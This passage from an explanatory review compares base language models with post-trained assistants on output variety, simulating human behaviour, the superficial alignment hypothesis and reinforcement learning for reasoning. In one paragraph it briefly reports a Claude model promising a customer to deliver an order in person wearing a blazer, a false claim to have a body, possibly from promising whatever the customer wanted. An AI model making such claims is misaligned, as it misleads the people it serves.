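| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% | Compass |

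A base model can therefore be as repetitive as an assistant when the prompt suggests that an assistant is writing. Yang, Li and Holtzman found a similar effect when they had a small assistant supply a word wherever the Llama 3 70B base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the text, and the base model's branching factor dropped afterwards.

But time is the most striking of the five topics, and on the others the favourite usually made up well under half of the samples. The two Llama columns agree only on time and doubt, so SFT didn't simply reveal what the Llama base model already preferred. The researchers suggest that a base model holds several competing preferences and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones. The output from the bare prompts may also have looked more varied than it was, because it was messier, which made it harder for the program to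 identify the comparison.

Three worked examples had much the same effect as the friendly opening, but only if they were clichés. When the prompt contained well-known metaphors, 82% of samples called time a river. With less familiar metaphors, 27% did, and the rest included 26 other comparisons. This fits the mixture formula, since "Time is a river" is a better prediction for a list of clichés than for a list of fresh images.

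The opening "Sure! Happy to help." also makes the result harder to interpret, because it sounds like a chatbot. All three base models are recent enough to have been pretrained on assistant-style text, so the opening may lead them to imitate earlier assistants, whose habits came partly from their own post-training. The experiment therefore shows that the favourites were present by the end of pretraining, but not that they came from ordinary human writing. Repeating it with Pythia, or another base model from before ChatGPT, would help to distinguish the influence of human writing from that of earlier assistants.

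The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It covers five topics and one kind of task, and its fine-tuning experiments used only one base model. Claude generated the metaphors in the training data, so even the 30 format examples may have carried some of an assistant's style. The researchers didn't search pretraining data in detail, though a preliminary check suggested that the frequency of a comparison in that data isn't enough to predict the favourite.

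### Is the extra variety any good?

A base model's answers can also be varied because they are badly written. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, drew ten answers to each of a set of open-ended requests from Llama 3 8B and its chat version. On average, the base model's ten answers fell into 8.13 groups with different meanings, and the chat version's into 2.58. An answer that drifts into another user's question counts as a separate group. A reward model gave the base model's answers an average quality score of 1.28, compared with 7.62 for the chat version's.

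One solution is to count only the different answers that are good enough to use. Suppose a base model gives eight different answers out of ten, but only two are usable, while an assistant gives three different answers, all usable. The assistant is more varied by this measure, even though the base model gave more different answers overall. Fortier and colleagues note that Shypula and colleagues (2026) found preference-tuned models could be more varied than both base and SFT models once quality was taken into account.

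The adjustment depends on who judges quality. A reward model learns from human preferences, so if raters favour typical text, its scores for unusual answers will be too low and the assistant will look better than it should. The poetry contests avoid part of this problem because human judges rated originality and preference separately, and they found the base model's best poems more original. So some of the extra variety is worth having, but the raw number of different answers overstates how much.

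Wang, Yang and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of base models and assistants by switching between the two from word to word. One version uses the base model where its prediction is uncertain, since several continuations may be reasonable there, and uses the assistant for punctuation and formatting. Their best version scored 21.3% higher on a combined measure of variety and quality than the strongest alternative that also required no further training.

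More variety isn't always an improvement either. Skobelev and colleagues asked whether a model's answers are as varied as those of the people it is supposed to imitate. Their measure is the chance that two separate answers to the same question are the same:

collision ratio = chance that two of the model's answers match / chance that two people's answers match

If people split evenly between yes and no, two of them agree 50% of the time. If 90% of a model's answers are yes, two of its answers match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, so the ratio of the model's agreement rate to the human rate is 1.64. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than people.

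Skobelev and colleagues tested four small Gemma and Qwen assistants before and after fine-tuning them on real human answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on three large opinion surveys, which means their answers were too uniform. On programming problems, where a program scored how similar two solutions were, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied and others too uniform. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

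All four models had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't compare them with base models. It does show that SFT needn't reduce variety, and can restore it if the training answers are numerous and varied enough.

### Which stage is responsible?

Estimates of how much each training stage reduces variety differ even when researchers use the same measure. Yang, Li and Holtzman calculated the branching factor for stories at several checkpoints. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT reduced it more than DPO did (42.3% against 20.5%), but in the 13B version DPO reduced it more (25.6% against 14.9%). In a third set of models, SFT cut it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or RLHF then cut it to about 2.17. This second drop was smaller with a version of DPO that kept collecting preferences on the model's newest answers.

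Other studies are just as divided. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu counted clusters of answers to questions about misconceptions and found that SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Skobelev and colleagues cite one study in which the training stage that reduced variety most differed between model families. They cite another in which RLHF made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety when models followed instructions.

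Pretraining is the best-supported explanation for which answers assistants favour. The base model already preferred the number 7, and a single extra example strengthened an existing preference for a metaphor but didn't create a new one for a sandwich. However, a base model given a bare prompt usually shows these preferences less strongly, so pretraining alone doesn't explain why assistants repeat themselves by default.

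SFT accounts for much of the loss of variety in Olmo 3, the smaller OLMo 2 and the hide-and-seek game. Preference optimisation matters more in the larger OLMo 2, in rock, paper, scissors and in Liu's results, and the jump after DPO in Tülu 3 also points to it. Typicality bias may explain the losses at this later stage. Both SFT and preference optimisation can substantially reduce variety, so RLHF is not the only cause.

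Comparing checkpoints can't fully separate the effects of the two stages because, as with sycophancy, a new model can pick up the effects of preference optimisation during SFT by imitating answers that other assistants wrote. A better test would train two copies of one base model on the same requests, one with answers from many different people and the other with answers from an assistant. If only the copy trained on the assistant's answers became repetitive, the cause would be the data and not SFT itself.

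## Which kind of model predicts better what people say and do?

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants, for example to pilot a survey or to play customers in a test of a new chatbot. They usually pick an assistant, because it follows instructions and gives tidy answers. But the more helpful model may not be the better stand-in, because post-training mostly rewards good answers, and predicting people includes predicting their mistakes and disagreements.

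### Twenty-six million responses

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They built Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. In one experiment, people saw strings of letters such as "bunkpunk" and "seaplane" and pressed one key if the string was a real word and another if it wasn't. In the example transcript printed in the paper, the participant wrongly rejected "seaplane", and a model scores well on that response only if it gave the mistake a high probability.

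Fit is measured by the same logarithmic penalty, or loss, as in pretraining, averaged over people's actual responses, so lower is better. The Qwen2.5 72B base model did best, with an average loss of 1.557. That corresponds to a typical probability of 21% for what the person really did, although the figure mixes two-key choices with harder tasks such as free word association.

To compare a base model with its post-trained versions, they calculated an effect size for each experiment and averaged the results:

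d = (average loss after post-training − average loss of the base model) / typical spread of the losses

The base model's average advantage in loss, measured as Cohen's d, was 0.11 over models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over models extended to handle images. The base model had the lower loss in almost every pairing across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. These differences are small, since researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 a small effect. If the losses were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a loss drawn at random from the base model was lower than one drawn from the assistant about 53% of the time.

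The gap varied with the type of experiment, averaging 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for language tasks, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts, that a base model learns these shortcuts from people's writing, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

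The gap also grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. This is only one model family, but the growth is a little surprising because Qwen was adding instructions and model-written text to its pretraining over much of this period, which should have made its base models more like assistants.

### Is it only overconfidence?

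Assistants concentrate their probability on fewer answers, and that alone would raise their loss. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that gives A 60% has an average loss of 0.67, and one that gives A 95% has a loss of 1.23. But both models rank A first, so both would be right for 60% of people if they had to name one answer.

Binz and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy, on experiments with a fixed set of options. The post-trained models were less accurate too, so they must sometimes rank the options differently from the base models. Overconfidence can't be the only cause of the gap, then, but it could still be a large part. A researcher could measure its share by raising each assistant's temperature until its predictions best fit people's choices and seeing how much of the gap remains.

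The chat template doesn't explain the gap either. Every model received plain text in the main comparison, and the assistants did even worse with their own templates, especially in the Qwen3 family.

### Writing the user's side of a conversation

Developers also use models to play users when they train and test chatbots. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that base models suit this job better than post-trained models. They call a base model a persona mixture model because its forecast combines many possible speakers, just as the mixture formula combines kinds of document. A conversation usually leaves open who is speaking, so a simulated user's messages should vary. They argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the conversation, which is useful in an assistant but not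 in a simulated user.

Researchers claim that base models predict people's messages better than chat assistants do, follow the flow of human conversation more closely and keep more of the variety of human language. To test this, they took seven matched pairs of base models and chat assistants and had each model write eight versions of a person's next message. The conversations came from Reddit, two collections of chatbot logs and two sets of planning or booking dialogues.

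On MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text overlap in meaning and style, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 for Reddit and the chatbot logs. Their chat versions scored much lower. But MAUVE compares messages without the conversations they belong to, so a model could score well with realistic comments posted under the wrong threads. Likelihoods are better evidence of how well a model predicts messages in context. Base models assigned human messages about the same likelihood as their own, while assistants assigned very high likelihood to their own text and much lower likelihood to human text.

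Kang and colleagues measured variety on Reddit by shared wording, shared meaning, and the Vendi score, which estimates how many different messages a set contains. The Vendi score applies the same e^entropy formula as the branching factor, but to the similarities between messages. Two messages with a similarity of 0.8 count as 1.4 messages, and two with a similarity of 0.2 count as nearly 2. Base models were more varied on all three measures in every pair. The researchers removed exact duplicates first, which probably made the assistants look more varied than they were. They had only one human reply per thread, so these measures can't show whether the base models were as varied as people or more so.

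A trip-planning task shows the difference most clearly. The user had a private list of wishes, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The person and the base model both said they were fine. The assistant said it was good and immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. An automatic annotator found 2.8 to 6.6 of the listed wishes per message from the assistants, compared with 0.9 from people and 0.9 to 1.2 from base models. Some of that gap arose because the assistants copied the list's wording, which made their wishes easier to spot.

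### One model writes and the other chooses

Some of what base models write in this role makes no sense. In one chatbot log, the person asked the chatbot what version it was. The base model's replacement for that question was "How can we make you the me?"

Kang and colleagues deal with this by pairing the two kinds of model in what they call a tandem model. The base model writes several candidate messages, and an assistant selects one. In one version the assistant first plans what the user would want to do next, and in another it takes the first candidate that meets a list of criteria. In both versions the assistant has to copy the chosen message exactly, so it can't rewrite it in its own style.

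The tandem stayed close to the base models on MAUVE and variety, and it best matched the order in which people do things in a booking dialogue, such as making a request and then giving a detail. The table shows how far each model's sequences differed from people's, where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common.

| Model | Single acts | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 0.088 | 0.219 | 0.280 |
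| Mistral Small 24B, base | 0.181 | 0.277 | 0.330 |
| Mistral Small 24B, chat | 0.195 | 0.299 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.175 | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat | 0.119 | 0.273 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.180 | 0.282 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 0.184 | 0.354 | 0.389 |

The tandem has a larger advantage here than the base models have over the assistants, and the Qwen2.5 assistant clearly beat its base model on single acts. A program labelled the models' messages, whereas the human messages already had labels, so labelling errors may account for part of every figure. The assistants also received an instruction to continue as the user, while the base models received only the conversation. Still, selection is an easy way to use an assistant's judgement without using its prose.

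### Where assistants predict better

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that base models have a large advantage, within limits. They compared 120 matched pairs of base models and assistants on 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games, such as how to split a sum of money or whether to trust a seller. For each pair, they checked which model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions. The base model did better in 213 of the 235 usable comparisons. It still did better about five times as often as the assistant when both received prompts in the same format. Telling the models to predict what a human would do made no real difference.

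The results changed when there was no history to go on. The table counts the pairs in which each kind of model did better.

| Decisions | Base model better | Assistant better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
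| One-off games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be chance, but the other reversals are not. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. In one-off games people play fairly close to the textbook solution, and the assistants' predictions were closer to it than the base models'. Over several rounds people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, so the textbook solution predicts their behaviour poorly.

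A simpler explanation may be that base models are good at continuing a pattern, and someone who has turned down three offers will often turn down the fourth. This would also explain why Binz and colleagues, whose transcripts include the person's earlier responses, found that base models predicted better in every type of experiment, including risky choices. Shapira and colleagues tried a prompt without the dialogue history, but too few pairs gave usable probabilities for a comparison.

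Assistants also do well at predicting how a whole group will answer a single question. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 collections of survey questions, moral dilemmas and other choices. In simplified form, their score is

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an even split between the options)

The score compares a model's error with the error of predicting an even split. If 70% of people say yes, an even split is off by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 65% is off by 5 points and scores 75, while one that predicts 90% is off by 20 and scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 assistant, scored highest at 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 as an assistant. Among small models, base models often scored higher than assistants, and the 7B OLMo 2 assistant scored −21.4, far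 worse than an even split.

Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the assistants to write out percentages, because assistants did much better that way. The comparison is therefore between different methods as well as different models. An assistant that writes "70% would say yes" is reporting what it has learned about a group, which is a different task from answering as one of its members.

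Even with this method, post-training helped only where people largely agreed, raising the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as opinions became more divided and disappeared at about 80% of the maximum entropy, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On the most divided questions, the base models were better.

### Must a model that acts well predict badly?

The idea of a trade-off is older than these results. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with assistants made from them by RLHF. The assistants were worse at predicting the next token in every kind of text, including records of conversations with assistants. Training the assistants further on the same kinds of text didn't close the gap.

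Li and colleagues argued that this loss of predictive ability helps assistants write long answers. One odd sentence can derail a long answer, so a model that has to finish a task benefits from making its own later text predictable. In 100 answers to the same prompt, an assistant typically repeated certain phrases word for word and in the same order, like the headings of an outline. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the answers. A model that predicts other people's writing instead needs to give some probability to every plausible continuation. They concluded that a model of a given size must give up some of one ability to gain the other.

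The newer studies partly support the idea that better assistants make worse predictors. Current post-training makes models worse at predicting individual people over a long session, and the widening gap in Qwen fits this idea. But the trade-off isn't general, because assistants predicted one-off choices and widely shared opinions better than their base models did.

It is less clear whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of experiments. It predicted people better than its base model even on new tasks, with an effect of 0.28, so further training needn't harm prediction. But Centaur was trained to predict participants, not to help users, so it doesn't show that one model can do both. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses the same method on 14 smaller models and deliberately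 starts from base versions.

In principle, a single model could act as an assistant inside its chat template and predict text outside it. Current models do this only partly, since removing the template improved the assistants' predictions but their base models still predicted better. Li and colleagues suggested using both kinds of model in one system instead, and the tandem is an early version of such a system.

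### What a simulated participant can show

An assistant is often the only practical choice. The strongest models have no public base version, and base models can be sensitive to the answer format. When Shapira and colleagues replaced a structured answer format with a looser one, the probability that base models assigned to the permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. Base models are also more likely to write offensive text, which may be realistic but is a problem if human participants will read it.

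Researchers who study only an assistant can draw conclusions about that assistant, such as how it bargains. They can also use it to find confusing instructions or suggest hypotheses before recruiting people. To draw conclusions about people, they need human data to check against. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a good example, in which researchers had people lead teams of AI agents and separately measured how well the same people led human teams. The leaders' scores in the two settings correlated at 0.81, which supports using the AI version as a test of leadership, at least for similar tasks.

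Without such a check, the safest claims concern average answers to single questions on which people mostly agree. Claims about how much people disagree are much weaker, because assistants answer too uniformly. Hu and colleagues also found that even the best assistants often predicted answers worse than an even split would on questions about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, traits that post-training discourages.

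Claims about predicting particular individuals have the least support. Binz and colleagues preceded each transcript with an interview that gave details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and diagnoses. This barely changed how well any model predicted that person, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. The details may have added little because the transcript already showed the person's earlier choices, and they could matter more for a single question. But a short list of traits fits many different people, as Kang and colleagues point out, so an assistant told to answer as a 35-year-old German nurse may sound convincing without predicting any actual nurse better.

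## How much of an assistant's behaviour can its base model explain?

Base models already refuse some harmful requests and favour the number 7. If post-training mostly selects and strengthens what a model learned in pretraining, someone who knows the base model well should be able to predict much of what its assistant does.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the strong form of this claim the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it only which formats to use with users.

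### Early evidence from very little training

Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA 1 on just 1,000 examples, with no preference optimisation. Three-quarters of the examples came from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others. Human judges compared the model's answers with those of other assistants on 300 requests. They rated the model's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude and 58% with Google's Bard.

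LLaMA 1's training text predates ChatGPT, so LIMA is cleaner evidence than most later work. But the percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, and comparing single replies is weak evidence about performance on difficult tasks such as long proofs. The researchers also graded some answers themselves. Of the answers to 20 requests unlike any training example in format, 4 failed.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B Chat with its base model token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and in its top three in 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style or safety, such as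 "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and were most common near the start of an answer.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continued text that the assistant had started. After "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the obvious continuation for either model. A single token can also determine the rest of a reply. If the assistant begins with "Sorry" where the base model would have begun with "Sure", the models may agree on every later token even though the assistant refused the request and the base model would have accepted it.

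Lin and colleagues then tried to make a base model act as an assistant without further training. Their prompt, URIAL, was about 1,000 tokens long and contained a description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples in the style of ChatGPT. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the model's answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

| Model | Base, no examples | Base with URIAL | Chat version |
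|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The gains are large, but the examples imitated ChatGPT's style and the judges were ChatGPT and GPT-4, which may have favoured answers like their own. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that URIAL still did worse than instruction tuning on another benchmark, especially with stronger base models. Adding more and better examples narrowed the gap. Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

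In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) fine-tuned four base models on answers without the questions, and the models could still follow instructions. Human judges accepted 84% of the replies from Gemma 2 2B and 90% of those from the 9B version. A GPT-4 judge preferred the answers-only 9B model to a copy trained on question-answer pairs in 40% of comparisons.

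An and colleagues also tested refusals, adding between 100 and 500 of them to 1,000 ordinary answers and again leaving out the requests. The resulting models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as copies trained on the requests and answers together. However, each refusal explained which safety policy applied, so it also described the kind of request to refuse. Ordinary answers also reveal what was asked, for example when one begins by offering to plan a three-day trip to Paris. Since the base models date from 2023 and 2024, they may also have learned from chatbot text which answers go with which requests.

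Neither kind of fine-tuning made the models better at maths. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.7% on the school problems in GSM8K before fine-tuning, 51.0% after training on pairs of instructions and answers, and 43.6% after training on answers alone. This fits the idea that general instruction data teaches a model how to present its answers, but it doesn't show that training designed to improve maths would be just as superficial.

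### How much information does post-training add?

The dispute arises partly because the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that the early studies show that superficial methods work to some degree, but don't show how much of post-training is superficial.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure:

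complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a target score

The program can include a prompt, some training examples or a small add-on to the model's parameters. The hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program if it can use a pretrained model, but a very long one otherwise. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers search for short programs and report the shortest they find.

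They use the model to compress the prompt or examples. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token the model gives a 50% probability takes one bit, and one it gives 1% takes about 6.6. Text that the model finds likely therefore takes few bits to store.

The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used checkpoints from before midtraining for most of their experiments, so the instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining can't explain this improvement. The model could evidently do most of these problems already, and needed very little information to start doing them.

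Post-training also raised the best score that any program could reach. For SmolLM3 3B, the best maths score rose from 58.4% with the pretrained model to 82.8% with the post-trained one. So post-training made good performance easier to bring out and also improved it, although the post-training data included the training problems for this test.

Program length also doesn't measure how hard the program is to find. A six-digit code is short, but a thief who doesn't know it may need a million tries to open the safe. Post-training could likewise produce a change that is simple to describe but that no user would have found by prompting.

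### The base-model lens

A looser form of the hypothesis is useful for explaining an assistant's mistakes. On this view, a strange reply is a habit from pretraining that post-training failed to remove. This can explain almost any reply, though, because a base model will write nearly any sentence given the right prompt. Four well-known kinds of mistake fit this view, but each also has another plausible explanation.

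In a famous riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon can't operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. Some assistants still answer "his mother" when the riddle is changed to make clear that the surgeon is the father. One possible explanation is that the base model saw the original answer on many web pages, and the familiar opening leads the assistant to repeat it. Alternatively, the assistant may be bad at working out family relationships. To test this, a researcher could put the same relationships into an unfamiliar story, perhaps about a judge and a defendant. An assistant that was only repeating the remembered answer should get the new story right.

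Post-training may also have strengthened the stock answer, since riddles with a known solution make convenient training problems. If so, the probability of "mother" should rise between the base model and later checkpoints, whereas it should be highest in the base model if the stock answer comes only from pretraining.

The base model may also explain why the Claude model promised to deliver an order in person, wearing a blazer. Its conversation resembled messages between a shop and a customer, and the people in such messages have bodies. But training on human preferences could also have taught Claude to promise whatever the customer seemed to want. A test would vary the format and the customer's request separately. Half of the customers would ask to meet someone and half would prefer a locker, and each conversation would appear either as normal messages or as database records. If claims to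 have a body depend mostly on the format, that supports the base-model explanation, but if they depend on what the customer wants, preference training is the better explanation.

Assistants sometimes address the wrong people. When a user asked OpenAI's o3 to summarise a Reddit discussion, it wrote "Many of you", as if speaking to the people in the discussion. On the base-model explanation, o3 had started to continue the Reddit page. But o3 may instead have interpreted the prompt as a request for something to post there, which is a common request. If so, telling it that the summary is private should remove the error, whereas this should not help if o3 was continuing the page. Putting the comments in a spreadsheet, so that they look less like a Reddit page, should help more if the base-model explanation is right.

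An assistant asked for one random digit tends to give the same one each time, but its choices can become more even once the reply already contains a batch of random digits. The base-model explanation is that the web contains long lists of random digits, which a base model learns to continue with nearly equal probabilities. However, assistants asked for ten numbers at once also looked more random, mostly because they avoided repeats. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could start the reply with ten truly random digits and let the model write another hundred. In a random sequence, about ten of those hundred would match the digit just before them. If the assistant uses all the digits equally often but almost never repeats one immediately, it is avoiding repetition and hasn't recovered the base model's skill.

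Running the same prompts on the matched base model would make all four tests more informative. That isn't possible for Claude or o3, because their developers haven't released the base models. For the most widely used assistants, explanations based on the base model therefore often remain guesses.

### What does reinforcement learning add to reasoning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is harder to explain as a change of format. The model attempts problems and learns from its own successes, so it might develop methods that its base model never used. To test this, researchers compare how many problems the base model and the trained model can each solve when given many attempts.

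If a model solves a problem in a share p of its samples, the chance that at least one of k samples is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem solved in 2% of samples has a pass@1 of 2%. With 256 attempts, the chance of failing every time is 0.98^256, or 0.6%, so pass@256 is 99.4%. Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a test. In an invented test with two problems, training could raise one average and lower the other:

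| Model | Solves problem A | Solves problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

A user who wants one answer would prefer the trained model, although the base model can solve more of the test.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. Their maths comparisons used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models and versions trained from them by reinforcement learning alone. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on a held-out set of competition problems, in per cent:

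| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. Further training raised pass@1 little and lowered pass@256 more.

On one set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more likely solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent and doesn't create new ones. Lost variety explains only part of why the trained model solved fewer problems, because raising its temperature to match the base model's entropy didn't close the gap.

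The reversal is less consistent across benchmarks in Yue and colleagues' own figures than they describe. On the easier MATH500 problems, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% in the first 150 training steps and fell below the base model's score only later. Their coding and image tests started from models that had already been fine-tuned, so only the maths results compare true base models with their trained versions.

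### Lucky answers and problems that training loses

A base model may also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The 30 problems come from AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. By this measure, the version of Qwen2.5 32B trained with reinforcement learning beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. The base model can't have memorised the 2025 problems, because they came out after its training data ended.

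They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, sound reasoning earns more reward on average, so training makes it more common. But flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer earns the same reward, and many of the trained model's correct answers still had errors in their reasoning.

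The result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from DeepSeek R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning. The judge may be better at following solutions in the style of such models than messy ones from a base model. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the base model's solutions by hand and found sound reasoning on 5 of 6 hard AIME problems, which suggests that lucky guesses don't explain everything. The advantage also didn't appear on every problem set. The base model soon caught up on two easier sets, and Wen and colleagues found no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

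Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but deny that this shows the model learned nothing new. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model probably solves that problem often enough for its pass@256 to be near 100%. More practice on it can't raise that score but can narrow the model's answers and make it lose solutions to other problems. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

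*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, and training may settle on a wrong approach before the model tries the right one.

Chen and colleagues also found problems that the trained model could solve but the base model had failed 256 times, although more problems were solved only by the base model. Some of these gains may be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on hard tests rose above the base model's. The decline therefore depends on how developers use reinforcement learning.

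Even an increase in pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning gave it new abilities. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that OLMo 2 1B's pass@256 on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during reinforcement learning. They still conclude that training only made the model more likely to give its best solutions first, because it could already solve nearly all the problems and its internal signals for detecting mistakes hardly changed.

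### When better steps become a new ability

The difference between sharpening and learning gets smaller when a solution has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chances of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the proof about 12% of the time. Training has then made the model able to complete a proof that was out of reach for practical purposes, only by making it more reliable at steps it could already do.

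Whether a model learns to combine steps during reinforcement learning depends on what it practises. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising skills separately was not enough for models to learn to combine them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised problems joined in pairs, then were tested on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 73.7% of the chains after this training, and 46.4% after reinforcement learning without joined problems.

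The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it extended two-part solutions to longer chains if SFT had included some two-part examples. Without them it brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper notes that an earlier study found the opposite, so such examples may not always be necessary. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. After reinforcement learning, models solved larger puzzles than those in training and used arrangements of operations that had not come up there.

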